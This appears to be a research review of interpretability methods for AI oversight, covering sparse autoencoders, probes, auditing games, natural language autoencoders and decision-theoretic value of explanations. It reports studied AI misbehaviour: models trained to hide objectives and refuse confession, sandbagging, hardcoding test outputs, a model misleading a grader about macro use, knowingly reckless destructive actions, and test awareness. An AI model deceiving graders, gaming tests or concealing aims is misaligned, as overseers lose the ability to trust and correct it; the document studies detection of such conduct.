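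Erik Jenner wants more coarse maps of networks but doesn't require that people be able to read them. Programs that prove theorems or check software already use simplified descriptions that no person looks at. He also points to mechanistic anomaly detection, which Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) discusses in an interview with Filan (2023). It aims to flag unusual activity inside a network, in the hope of catching a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do harm. The detector has to recognise whether a new output arises in the same way as earlier ones, but nobody has to describe how they arise.

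ARC wants computers to find and use explanations. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes verifying networks with mathematical explanations instead of natural-language ones. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that if researchers can define such explanations formally and write a program that checks them, finding one becomes a search problem with an easily computed goal. A search could then handle networks far too large for people to study by hand.

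An explanation of this kind could also address failures too rare for random tests to reveal. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Methods that examine the model's internals might estimate the chance of such a failure without triggering it. Hilton's team tested several methods on language models with one to four layers, which are much smaller than the systems that most need overseeing.

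*Returning to ARC*, by ARC's executive director, describes the larger plan, which is to explain how a network achieves its behaviour in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and use the predictions to improve training. The plan assumes that good explanations exist and that finding them is not much harder than training the network. The director thinks the second assumption is less than 50% likely to be true and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

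A search for explanations may also miss what the overseer most needs to know. A participant in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, may contribute nothing to performance in training, so an explanation of why the model performs well could leave scheming out. Searching for explanations of everything else the model does would waste effort on details that don't matter.

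Even if an automated search for explanations works, someone has to decide whether to trust its results. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross proposes formal proof as the basis for that trust. A person then needs to trust only the statement proved and the program that checks the proof, not the much more complicated program that found it. Gross says the remaining obstacle is unstructured noise in networks, which has no pattern that a short proof could use. ARC considers proof too strict a standard and is looking for weaker mathematical arguments, which require more trust.

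The deployment example shows that misplaced trust can leave the overseer worse off. Suppose a program reads the activations and reports only whether the network is sound. If the overseer believes the program is right 90% of the time, she deploys the network whenever the report is favourable. If the program is actually right 60% of the time, she loses 0.6 on average. Without it, she would have rejected the network and lost nothing. She can avoid this loss by first testing the program on networks whose workings she already knows, provided they resemble the networks she will use it on.

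## Which levels have helped in tests of oversight?

An overseer can test an explanation method on models whose faults she already knows, and researchers have run many such tests on language models since 2025. In some, they check whether a method detects a problem that the overseer can name in advance, such as a harmful request. In others, they train a secret fault into a model and see whether an auditor can find it. Depending on the test, the auditor sees the model's behaviour alone, one variable read from its activations, a list of sparse features, or a prose description of the activations. Circuits appear mainly in case studies.

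Almost none of these tests change only the level of description. A tool that writes prose about activations also differs from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in its training and often in the layer it reads, so a higher score may be due to the method rather than the level.

### Detecting a known problem

A probe, the small classifier that reads one variable from the activations, needs labelled training examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes with probes that read SAE features. The comparison used one layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B and 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, the SAE probe used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples.

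There was good reason to expect a probe limited to a few meaningful features to do better than one that reads thousands of raw numbers, because it has less opportunity to fit accidental patterns in its training data. The advantage should be largest when examples are scarce or some labels are wrong.

The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five standard methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best score on validation data and then measured it on fresh test data. SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the options slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also didn't improve the average when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other.

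Two further tests compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear method. The SAE probe did no better when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks whose test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs, for example because the text was in another language, it often did worse. These tests come close to varying only the level of abstraction, because both probes are logistic regressions on the same layer, though they select and weight their inputs differently.

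Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to oversight. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The final test used request sources and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Each probe's score was the chance that it rated a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

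An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data well. With about 20 features, an SAE probe did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

One of their comparisons did keep the method fixed, training the same kind of linear probe on the original activations and on the SAE's reconstruction of them. The probe trained on the reconstruction scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar data but 0.048 lower on the new data. The SAE had apparently discarded information that mattered only for unfamiliar requests.

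SAE features are computed from the activations alone, so an ideal reasoner could never do better with the features than with the activations. A probe trained on limited data isn't an ideal reasoner, so the features could have helped it, but in these tests they mostly didn't. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the Google DeepMind team deprioritized fundamental SAE research.

### Finding a problem nobody has named

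*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) accepts these results but argues that they concern the wrong kind of task. SAEs lost on tasks that start from an already named concept, such as "Does this text mention dogs?" They did better when the task was to find the concept, as in "Which concepts predict that readers will click on a headline?" A probe can't answer the second question by itself, because training it requires examples already labeled for a particular concept.

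Smith and colleagues found a flaw in an early version of their data through a feature that responded to question marks. The harmless requests included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so the linear probe might have scored well by detecting questions. The researchers corrected the data before running their main comparison. They doubt that they would have noticed the flaw with linear probes alone.

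But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by reading the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which a promising result for SAEs disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative. The reply from Peng and colleagues therefore needs its own evidence, from tasks in which the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

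### A game with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden fault into a model and others try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues later used a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden objective in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), which describes how the variant was trained.

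The model first learned from invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. Some of the biases are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases when answering users and to conceal that it was doing so.

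The level of description matters a great deal in this game. An auditor who reads the model's answers might notice the chocolate, and an engineer could then train that habit away, but 46 others would remain. The description "It does whatever it believes reward models score highly" is shorter, covers all 47 habits, and suggests what the model might do about the remaining five.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. That count doesn't show that any particular level of abstraction helped. Even if every team had the same chance of finding it, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%.

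Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents to repeat the game with different tools. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. Both SAEs work at the same level of abstraction, so the level can't explain the difference. The successful SAE may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating text, and an overseer without the developer's training data couldn't build one like it.

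Behaviour alone isn't always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game from 2025, in which access to only inputs and outputs was insufficient for auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Prose and features on the same model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the Marks game to test a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, *V*, turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the second, *R*, has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises

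$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(V(h))\|^2.$$

An SAE minimises the same kind of error, but uses a list of feature strengths instead of text. The formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To make it readable, the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries, then use a penalty to keep the writing from drifting too far. The finished tools recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

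The auditors were AI agents that could talk to the model. In different runs, they also had an NLA, an SAE, a search of the training data, or a combination of these. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to any training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help in any set-up. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not those that could search only the text from the first stage, because they found the Oxford documents quickly without it.

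The SAE's features were too fine-grained for this task. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The NLA's prose described the same behaviour as an instance of a known bias, particularly at the marker where the model's answer begins. Agents with an NLA found no more individual quirks than other agents, but they more often connected the quirks to their common cause.

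This comparison is better controlled than most, because both tools read the same layer and were trained on the same general text. But the tools differ in method as well as level. The NLA started as a copy of a model trained on the Oxford documents, so it may have contained information about them from the beginning, an advantage the SAE lacked. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules so that a report could earn credit for evidence from the model's internals. They had reason to think the old rules undervalued such evidence, but the change made it easier to succeed with the kind of evidence their tool produces.

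In one case, NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions of reward-model bias in general, while those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through produced descriptions of specific biases but not of the general idea. So even with the same method, the level of description an overseer gets can depend on which layer she looks at.

The prose an NLA writes often contains false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements about the theme of a text are right more often than statements about details, and statements that recur at several positions are more likely to be true. An overseer can use these rules of thumb, but the researchers could test them only on claims about the input, because claims about what the model believes can't be checked against the text.

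### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to find out whether tools that work on one flawed model also work on others. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, then trained the models not to confess to them. The behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess correct.

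| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper program writes texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper program has the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Helper program writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

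The three best tools examine only behaviour, and all three use a helper program that generates many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%. The helper therefore added about 17 to 23 percentage points with no change of level, so differences between tools may not be due to the level they work at.

In AuditBench, SAE features provided little benefit overall. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, did better, beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The tools also read different layers and filtered their output differently, so AuditBench did not vary the level of abstraction alone. None of its 13 set-ups used circuits.

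Some successes don't show up in the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The investigating agent uncovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with SAE features, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two helper-based tools. The SAE features pointed the agent towards AI governance, and it then asked the right questions. This is the kind of discovery that Peng and colleagues have in mind, although other tools made it more reliably.

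In other cases, the features were relevant but the agents couldn't use them. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A person might have drawn the right conclusion from the same features. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) notes this difficulty, describing the outputs of earlier tools as complex objects that need interpretation.

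Descriptions of internals helped only when researchers had trained the fault into the model in certain ways. Some models learned the fault from documents about it, and others from example conversations. The weaker training against confession taught a model to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger training also penalised confessions. The table shows the average effect of the five tools that read or change activations, compared with ordinary chat.

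| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

The top row's average understates how well most of the tools did, because it includes the attempt to make models more honest, which scored 11 points below ordinary chat on these models. The other four averaged about 51%, compared with 40% for chat.

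*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result for internals. An auditor had to work out a secret that a model had learned to keep. Seeing information from the activations helped in most settings, and single words helped more than descriptions of SAE features. The words came from the logit lens, which converts activations in the middle of a network into predicted words, so the comparison changed the extraction method as well as the vocabulary. One set of models had also learned activation patterns biased towards their secret, which made the internal tools look unrealistically effective.

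### Internals in the safety reports of 2026

Developers now use several of these levels when they assess a new model. In the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools in its alignment assessment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the company also used prose descriptions in that assessment.

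Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian or another language. In one case, the prose explanation showed that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker even before the request mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a request translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

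A circuit-level description also helped in a case where the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The prose explanation suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The prose explanation referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

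In the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, prose descriptions were evidence against the model. The model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and set a variable in its script to indicate that it had used none. The prose described reasoning about how to mislead a grader, and none of that reasoning appeared in the model's output.

Prose descriptions can also show whether a model seems to recognise that it is being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model knows it is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions at 50 positions in each of many conversations with Opus 4.6. They found signs of this awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4%, and treated that as background noise. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate rose and fell as expected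 when the researchers changed the activations, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

These percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. In a test of whether it would blackmail someone, the model mentioned being tested in its output more often than the prose descriptions indicated. Even descriptions of the positions next to such a mention didn't reveal it. So a lack of signs in the prose doesn't prove that the model thought the situation was real.

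In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was roughly level with Opus 4.8, an earlier model, in tests of behaviour. The tests also showed that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. An analysis of the model's internals indicated that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This suggests that they are not honest mistakes, which better information might prevent.

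Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe diagnoses, not decisions about whether to release a model. Anthropic's researchers built the tools, chose the cases and interpreted the results, and Claude models did much of the grading. The checks of the prose against other methods also came from Anthropic. Outsiders can test the prose method on open models, for which the researchers released code and trained NLAs, but they can't repeat the readings of Claude without access to its activations.

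*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern about a later assessment. The evaluators were largely models from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The paper also argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognises a test. It concludes that the methods don't justify the confidence of some verdicts, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

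### Should oversight tasks decide?

Smith and colleagues argue for judging interpretability methods by what people can do with them. Nobody has a list of a network's true features to check an SAE against, so researchers have relied on indirect measures, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations. An SAE can improve on those measures without becoming more useful. They reason that a method that will eventually help with hard problems, such as detecting deception, should already make something possible that simpler methods don't. They admit that one result is weak evidence, since a method may fail on one task and suit another.

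In a later strategy statement, the Google DeepMind team says that useful work doesn't require near-complete understanding of a network. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative and unexpected insights but weak at being complete or precise. It would rather gather evidence about a specific incident, such as whether a model that sabotaged some code was scheming or confused, than try to prove that a model is safe.

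The argument against relying on task scores is that a shallow description can do well on today's tests and fail on the next model. *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a detector that is meant to track what a model believes but may instead track what the model thinks the user believes. It would score well as long as the two beliefs matched. The agenda also warns that current techniques may not work if future models use concepts foreign to people or reason without producing words.

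Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* similarly notes that developers often have to train monitors that read activations on invented examples of bad behaviour, without knowing in advance whether the monitors will recognise bad behaviour that a model produces on its own. Anthropic also wants to understand whether a model arrives at harmless-looking outputs "for the right reason", rather than judge its alignment by the outputs alone.

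AuditBench partly supports the objection, because tools that helped with one kind of model hindered work with another. But the objection also implies that more detailed descriptions of internals should work better under new conditions, and so far they haven't. On unfamiliar requests, the one-variable probe outperformed the SAE features. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools only on models with the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents, the best behavioural tool scored 87% with the weaker training and 83% with the stronger, while the tools that use internals helped with the weaker training but hurt with the stronger.

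These tests changed the inputs or the training, but none used a model with much greater abilities or with concepts that people lack. Detailed descriptions may yet help with such models. An overseer deciding about a current model has more reason to start with behaviour and simple probes, and to turn to features or prose for ideas about what to look for.

The overseer can also infer less from a success rate than it might seem when a model passes an audit. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often a tool would wrongly flag a sound model. Suppose an audit never does this. In the deployment example, the overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is faulty, and she gains 10 from deploying a sound model and loses 40 from deploying a faulty one. If the audit finds 58% of faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to about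 15%, and deploying gains 2.4 on average. But the average success rate was 22% on the models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. At that rate, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault only to 25%, and deploying loses 2.5 on average. She can't tell which rate applies without knowing how a fault would have got into the model.

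## What should be explained when the overseer's goals are unknown?

The person who writes an explanation (the explainer) needs to know an overseer's payoffs to calculate what the explanation is worth to her, and often doesn't know them. A developer may publish one safety report for regulators, customers and outside researchers, who will use it for different decisions. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for a company that sells predictions of skin disease to many healthcare providers. The providers have different treatments available, so the same mistake causes them different losses, and a single provider's losses change as its available treatments change.

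Most of the results relevant to this problem come from statistics, economics and learning theory. They are general theorems about information, and very few have been tested on trained networks.

### When one summary is better for every goal

A summary is a rule that sends each state of the network to one of a limited number of messages. A garbling never supports better decisions than the original summary. Blackwell's papers of 1951 and 1953 also prove the converse: a summary that is never better than another, whatever the overseer wants, must be a garbling of it. For two summaries φ and φ′, *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three conditions that are equivalent:

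1. φ′ is a garbling of φ.
2. Any way of acting that is open to an overseer with φ′ is also open to an overseer with φ.
3. Every ideal reasoner does at least as well with φ, whatever her payoffs and whatever probabilities she starts from.

In symbols, the first condition means that some table of probabilities γ, which turns messages of φ into messages of φ′, satisfies

$$\varphi'(m'\mid x)=\sum_m \gamma(m'\mid m)\,\varphi(m\mid x)$$

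for every state *x* and message *m′*.

Half of the proof is easy. An overseer who has φ can produce the message of φ′ herself and act as if she had been given it, so the first condition implies the second. The second implies the third because a wider choice of behaviour can't lower her best payoff.

For the other half, suppose φ′ is not a garbling of φ. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short argument that φ′ is then strictly better for some goal. Let each possible action be to announce one of the messages of φ′. An overseer with φ′ can announce the message she receives. An overseer with φ can't match this behaviour in every state, because if she could, φ′ would be a garbling of φ.

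Now write each behaviour *d* that is open to her as a table, with the probability of each action in each state. Mixing two of her behaviours gives a third, so her tables form a convex set, and the table for φ′ lies outside it. A flat surface can always separate such a set from a point outside. In algebra, there are numbers *v(a, x)* such that

$$\sum_{a,x} v(a,x)\,\varphi'(a\mid x)\;>\;\sum_{a,x} v(a,x)\,d(a\mid x)\quad\text{for every } d.$$

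Dividing *v(a, x)* by the probability of state *x* turns these numbers into payoffs, and an overseer with those payoffs does strictly better with φ′.

### Why the theorem rarely decides

A summary without randomness sorts the states into groups, one for each message. A second such summary is a garbling of the first only if it merges some of the first summary's groups or leaves them all unchanged. Merging leaves fewer messages, so if two summaries group the states differently but both use *k* messages, neither is a garbling of the other. Each is therefore strictly better than the other for some goal.

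A network with four possible states has 15 summaries of this kind. Leaving out the full record and the empty report, 13 remain, which form 78 pairs. The theorem ranks only 18 of those pairs, and in each the better summary uses three messages and the worse one uses two. It therefore gives almost no guidance to an explainer with a fixed amount of space, except to avoid noise, since a noisy copy of a report is a garbling of it.

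*Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) derives a less demanding ranking for a decision maker who starts from a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. This ranking allows the table γ to contain negative numbers, so it can rank some pairs that Blackwell's theorem can't. But it can't rank two different noiseless summaries with *k* messages each.

### Two facts and room for one bit

Suppose a network's state encodes whether the model's answer is deceptive (D) and whether the user's request is harmful (H). Each is true half the time, independently of the other. The explainer can send only one bit. One overseer scores 1 for judging D correctly and 0 otherwise. A second is scored the same way on H, and a third on whether D and H have the same truth value.

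| One-bit report | Overseer who needs D | Overseer who needs H | Overseer who needs to know if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whether D and H agree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whether both hold | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the first overseer knows that D holds when both facts hold, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, three equally likely cases remain and D is false in two of them, so she judges it false and is right two thirds of the time. Her average score is therefore ¼ + ¾ × ⅔ = 0.75. The only other noiseless one-bit reports each pick out one of the remaining three cases, and they have the same scores.

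The joint report is better than a report of D for two of the three overseers, even though it carries only about 0.81 bits about the network's state and a report of D carries one bit. The number of bits in each report is therefore not enough to decide which one to give.

When the inputs are 0 and 1 equally often, the two equalities in the thirteen-variable network are facts of this kind, and the network outputs whether they have the same truth value.

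### A finer summary may have to start over

The essay *Natural Abstraction* (paulom, 2023) shows that settling the coarse level of an explanation first and filling in detail later can fail, even for one overseer with one known goal. The essay uses an abstract grid of three rows and four columns, which we can read as twelve possible faults, with three kinds of fault in each of four modules.

All twelve faults are equally likely. An engineer can apply a remedy for one kind of fault, which is worth 4 if she picks the right kind, or replace one module, which is worth 5 if she picks the right module. A wrong choice is worth nothing. With three messages, the best summary reports the kind of fault, and she earns 4 every time. If the three messages reported the module instead, two of the four modules would have to share a message, and she would earn 3.75 on average. With four messages, the best summary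 reports the module, and she earns 5 every time.

The kind of fault gives no information about the module, so the best three-message summary and the best four-message summary share no information. If the explainer keeps reporting kinds and uses the fourth message for extra detail, that message can single out only one of the twelve faults, and the average rises from 4 to about 4.08. The explainer would need twelve messages, one for each fault, to raise the average to 5 this way.

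Nested dictionaries of features have a similar restriction, because every finer description has to include the coarse one. They may still be worth using, since real summaries will rarely conflict this badly, but it might not be possible to extend a good overview into a good detailed report.

Each extra message can also add more than the one before. In another of paulom's examples, a second message adds 8 to the best average payoff and a third adds 13. So even if the first added detail helps little, more detail may still be worth having.

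### Averaging over possible overseers

An explainer who doesn't know the goal can assign each possible goal a probability and pick the report with the highest average value. Suppose the reader needs D with probability *p* and H otherwise. Reporting D has an average value of 0.5 + 0.5*p*, reporting H has 1 − 0.5*p*, and the joint report has 0.75. If *p* is 0.8, these values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.75. All three tie at *p* = ½, and for any other *p* one of the two specialised reports is strictly best.

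Even if one reader has more at stake, the joint report can never have a higher average gain than both specialised reports. Compared with a blind guess, it gives each of these two readers exactly half the gain she would get from her own specialised report, so its average gain is halfway between those of the two specialised reports.

Averaging requires the explainer to put different people's payoffs on one scale. If readers who need H have ten times as much at stake as readers who need D, he should report H unless readers who need D are more than ten times as common. But he may have no defensible way to compare a regulator's stakes with a customer's.

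The explainer could avoid the comparison by choosing the report that most readers prefer, but there may be no such report, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three readers rank reports of three facts, D, H and G. The first ranks them D, H, G, the second H, G, D, and the third G, D, H. Two of the three then prefer D to H, two prefer H to G, and two prefer G to D. *Natural Abstraction* reports that the same problem arises when goals are drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, so the problem isn't limited to contrived groups of readers.

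### Planning for the worst case

A worst-case rule picks the report whose worst-off reader does best. In the two-fact example, it picks the joint report, which gives every reader in the table 0.75, while each of the other three reports leaves at least one reader at 0.5. The explainer could also toss a coin to decide whether to report D or H. The readers who need D or H would then each expect 0.75 before the toss, but one of them would have to guess after it.

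This rule needs no probabilities, but it needs a limited list of goals. Any noiseless summary shorter than the full record gives at least two states the same message, so it is worthless to an overseer whose payoff depends only on which of those two states has occurred. Over all conceivable goals, every such summary therefore has a lowest gain of zero, and the rule cannot rank them. For example, the joint report is worthless to an overseer who only needs to know whether neither fact holds. She will judge that at least one holds whichever report she gets, and she will be right 75% of the time.

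The answer therefore depends mostly on which readers are on the list. Adding one unusual reader can change the answer for everyone else, and an explainer who wants to favour a particular report can usually think of a reader who makes it look necessary.

### Overseers who differ only in their costs

Blackwell's theorem is easier to use when all the overseers need to know the same yes-or-no fact and differ only in how much they lose from mistakes. In the deployment example, an overseer gains 10 from deploying a sound network and loses some amount *L* from deploying a faulty one. She should deploy if the chance that the network is sound is above *L*/(10 + *L*). Her possible loss matters only because it determines this threshold and how much she has at stake.

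Guo and colleagues compare explanations when the payoffs are unclear by using a result from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024). The result shows that any decision about a yes-or-no fact breaks down into simple decisions with two actions and one threshold. If one explanation is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is therefore at least as valuable for every payoff.

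An overseer might have two imperfect explanations of a network that has a 70% chance of being sound. The strict one flags every faulty network but also half of the sound ones, while the lenient one never flags a sound network but misses half of the faulty ones.

| Loss from a faulty network | Overseer deploys above | Value of the strict explanation | Value of the lenient explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
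| 2 | 17% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 50% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 80% | 3.5 | 1 |

The strict explanation is better for every overseer who would lose more than about 23, and the lenient one is better for every overseer who would lose less. An explainer who knows only that all the overseers would lose at least 30 can therefore choose the strict explanation with confidence. This is the most practical of the methods for yes-or-no facts, because rough knowledge of the losses is often much easier to get than exact payoffs.

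Guo and colleagues also propose a single worst-case score, the lowest value of the information over all thresholds from 0 to 1. As they define it, this score is always zero, because an overseer with a threshold of 0 deploys no matter what she learns, so even perfect information has no value to her. The score becomes useful once the evaluator limits the thresholds to ones that real overseers might have. When Guo and colleagues measured features from a sparse autoencoder in their audit, they used one fixed payoff, accuracy, so they didn't test the robust method.

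### Forecasts that many overseers can trust

An explanation can also be a forecast, such as "this network will probably fail on new kinds of object". Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. Hu and Wu give an example in which half of the forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6, but the events happen 20% of the time after a forecast of 0.4 and 80% of the time after a forecast of 0.6. An overseer who acts only above 70% would wrongly hold back whenever she saw 0.6. If the forecaster changes the numbers to 0.2 and 0.8, an overseer can treat them as true probabilities whatever her payoffs. For forecasts that are only roughly calibrated, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a measure of the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose on average by trusting them.

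Calibration gets harder when there are many possible outcomes. A forecast over *C* outcomes is a list of *C* probabilities, and Zhao and colleagues note that full calibration of such lists takes an amount of data that grows exponentially with *C*. They weaken the requirement by asking only that the forecasts be good enough for people who choose among a limited number of actions. Their condition, decision calibration, is

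$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\big].$$

Here $\hat p(X)$ is the forecast for case *X*, *Y* is the real outcome, $\hat Y$ is an outcome drawn from the forecast, ℓ is a loss, and δ is a rule that turns forecasts into actions. The equation must hold for every loss in a chosen class and every rule that is best for some loss in that class.

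A decision maker whose loss belongs to the class gets two guarantees. First, she can calculate her average loss in advance, which matters when real outcomes arrive late or never. Second, she can't do better by adopting a rule designed for someone else's losses. The amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes and actions. Both guarantees apply to averages over many cases, not to any single case.

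Zhao and colleagues tested their method on neural networks that classify skin lesions and photographs, and found that it led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods. Those networks made predictions about the outside world, and none of these papers shows that the same procedure works for descriptions of a network's internals.

Calibration also doesn't determine which facts to report. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) points out that a forecaster who always gives the overall average is perfectly calibrated. An overseer who hears "70% likely to be sound" about every network can trust the number but learns nothing about the one she is overseeing. In the two-fact example, every one-bit report is calibrated if it comes with the right probabilities for D and H, so calibration can't be used to choose among them.

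### One predictor for many losses

Omniprediction adds a requirement that the forecasts be useful. An omnipredictor is a predictor that someone trains before choosing the loss. Once a loss ℓ is chosen, a simple rule $k_\ell$ picks the action that would be best if the forecast were true. In the definition that *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) gives, the resulting loss must be nearly as low as that of the best rule in a comparison class $\mathcal{C}$:

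$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,k_\ell(p(X)))\big]\le\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,c(X))\big]+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every loss in the class.}$$

A forecaster who always gives the average now fails whenever some rule in $\mathcal{C}$ does clearly better than ignoring the case.

Serving many losses can take little extra data. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) reports that some methods learn to serve a broad class of losses at nearly the best rate possible for one loss. *Panprediction* (2025) extends the idea to many downstream tasks as well as many losses.

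The size of the summary matters more for an overseer with limited time. In *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026) ask how many weighted sums of the inputs such a predictor has to keep. They prove that for a yes-or-no outcome a single sum is enough, followed by a function that turns it into a probability, even though different losses can favour different weights. An earlier method used about 1/ε² components, which is 10,000 for an ε of 0.01. For *K* possible outcomes and *d* input features, the number of sums needed in the worst case is the smaller of *d* and *K* − 1.

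This suggests that one well-chosen number could serve all overseers who want to know whether a network is sound. It helps less when they need different facts. D and H combine to give four outcomes, so a predictor that serves everyone may need three scores, each of which takes more than one bit because it has many possible values. The theorem also covers only certain families of losses and compares the predictor only with linear rules of limited size. It shows that a suitable predictor exists, but Bateni and colleagues don't establish an efficient way to learn one for general inputs.

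### Do most goals need the same variables?

The explainer's problem would mostly disappear if nearly all goals depended on the same few variables. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to hope that they do. Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. He hypothesises that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same ones. An overseer with unknown goals may well care about information that is relevant to many distant things.

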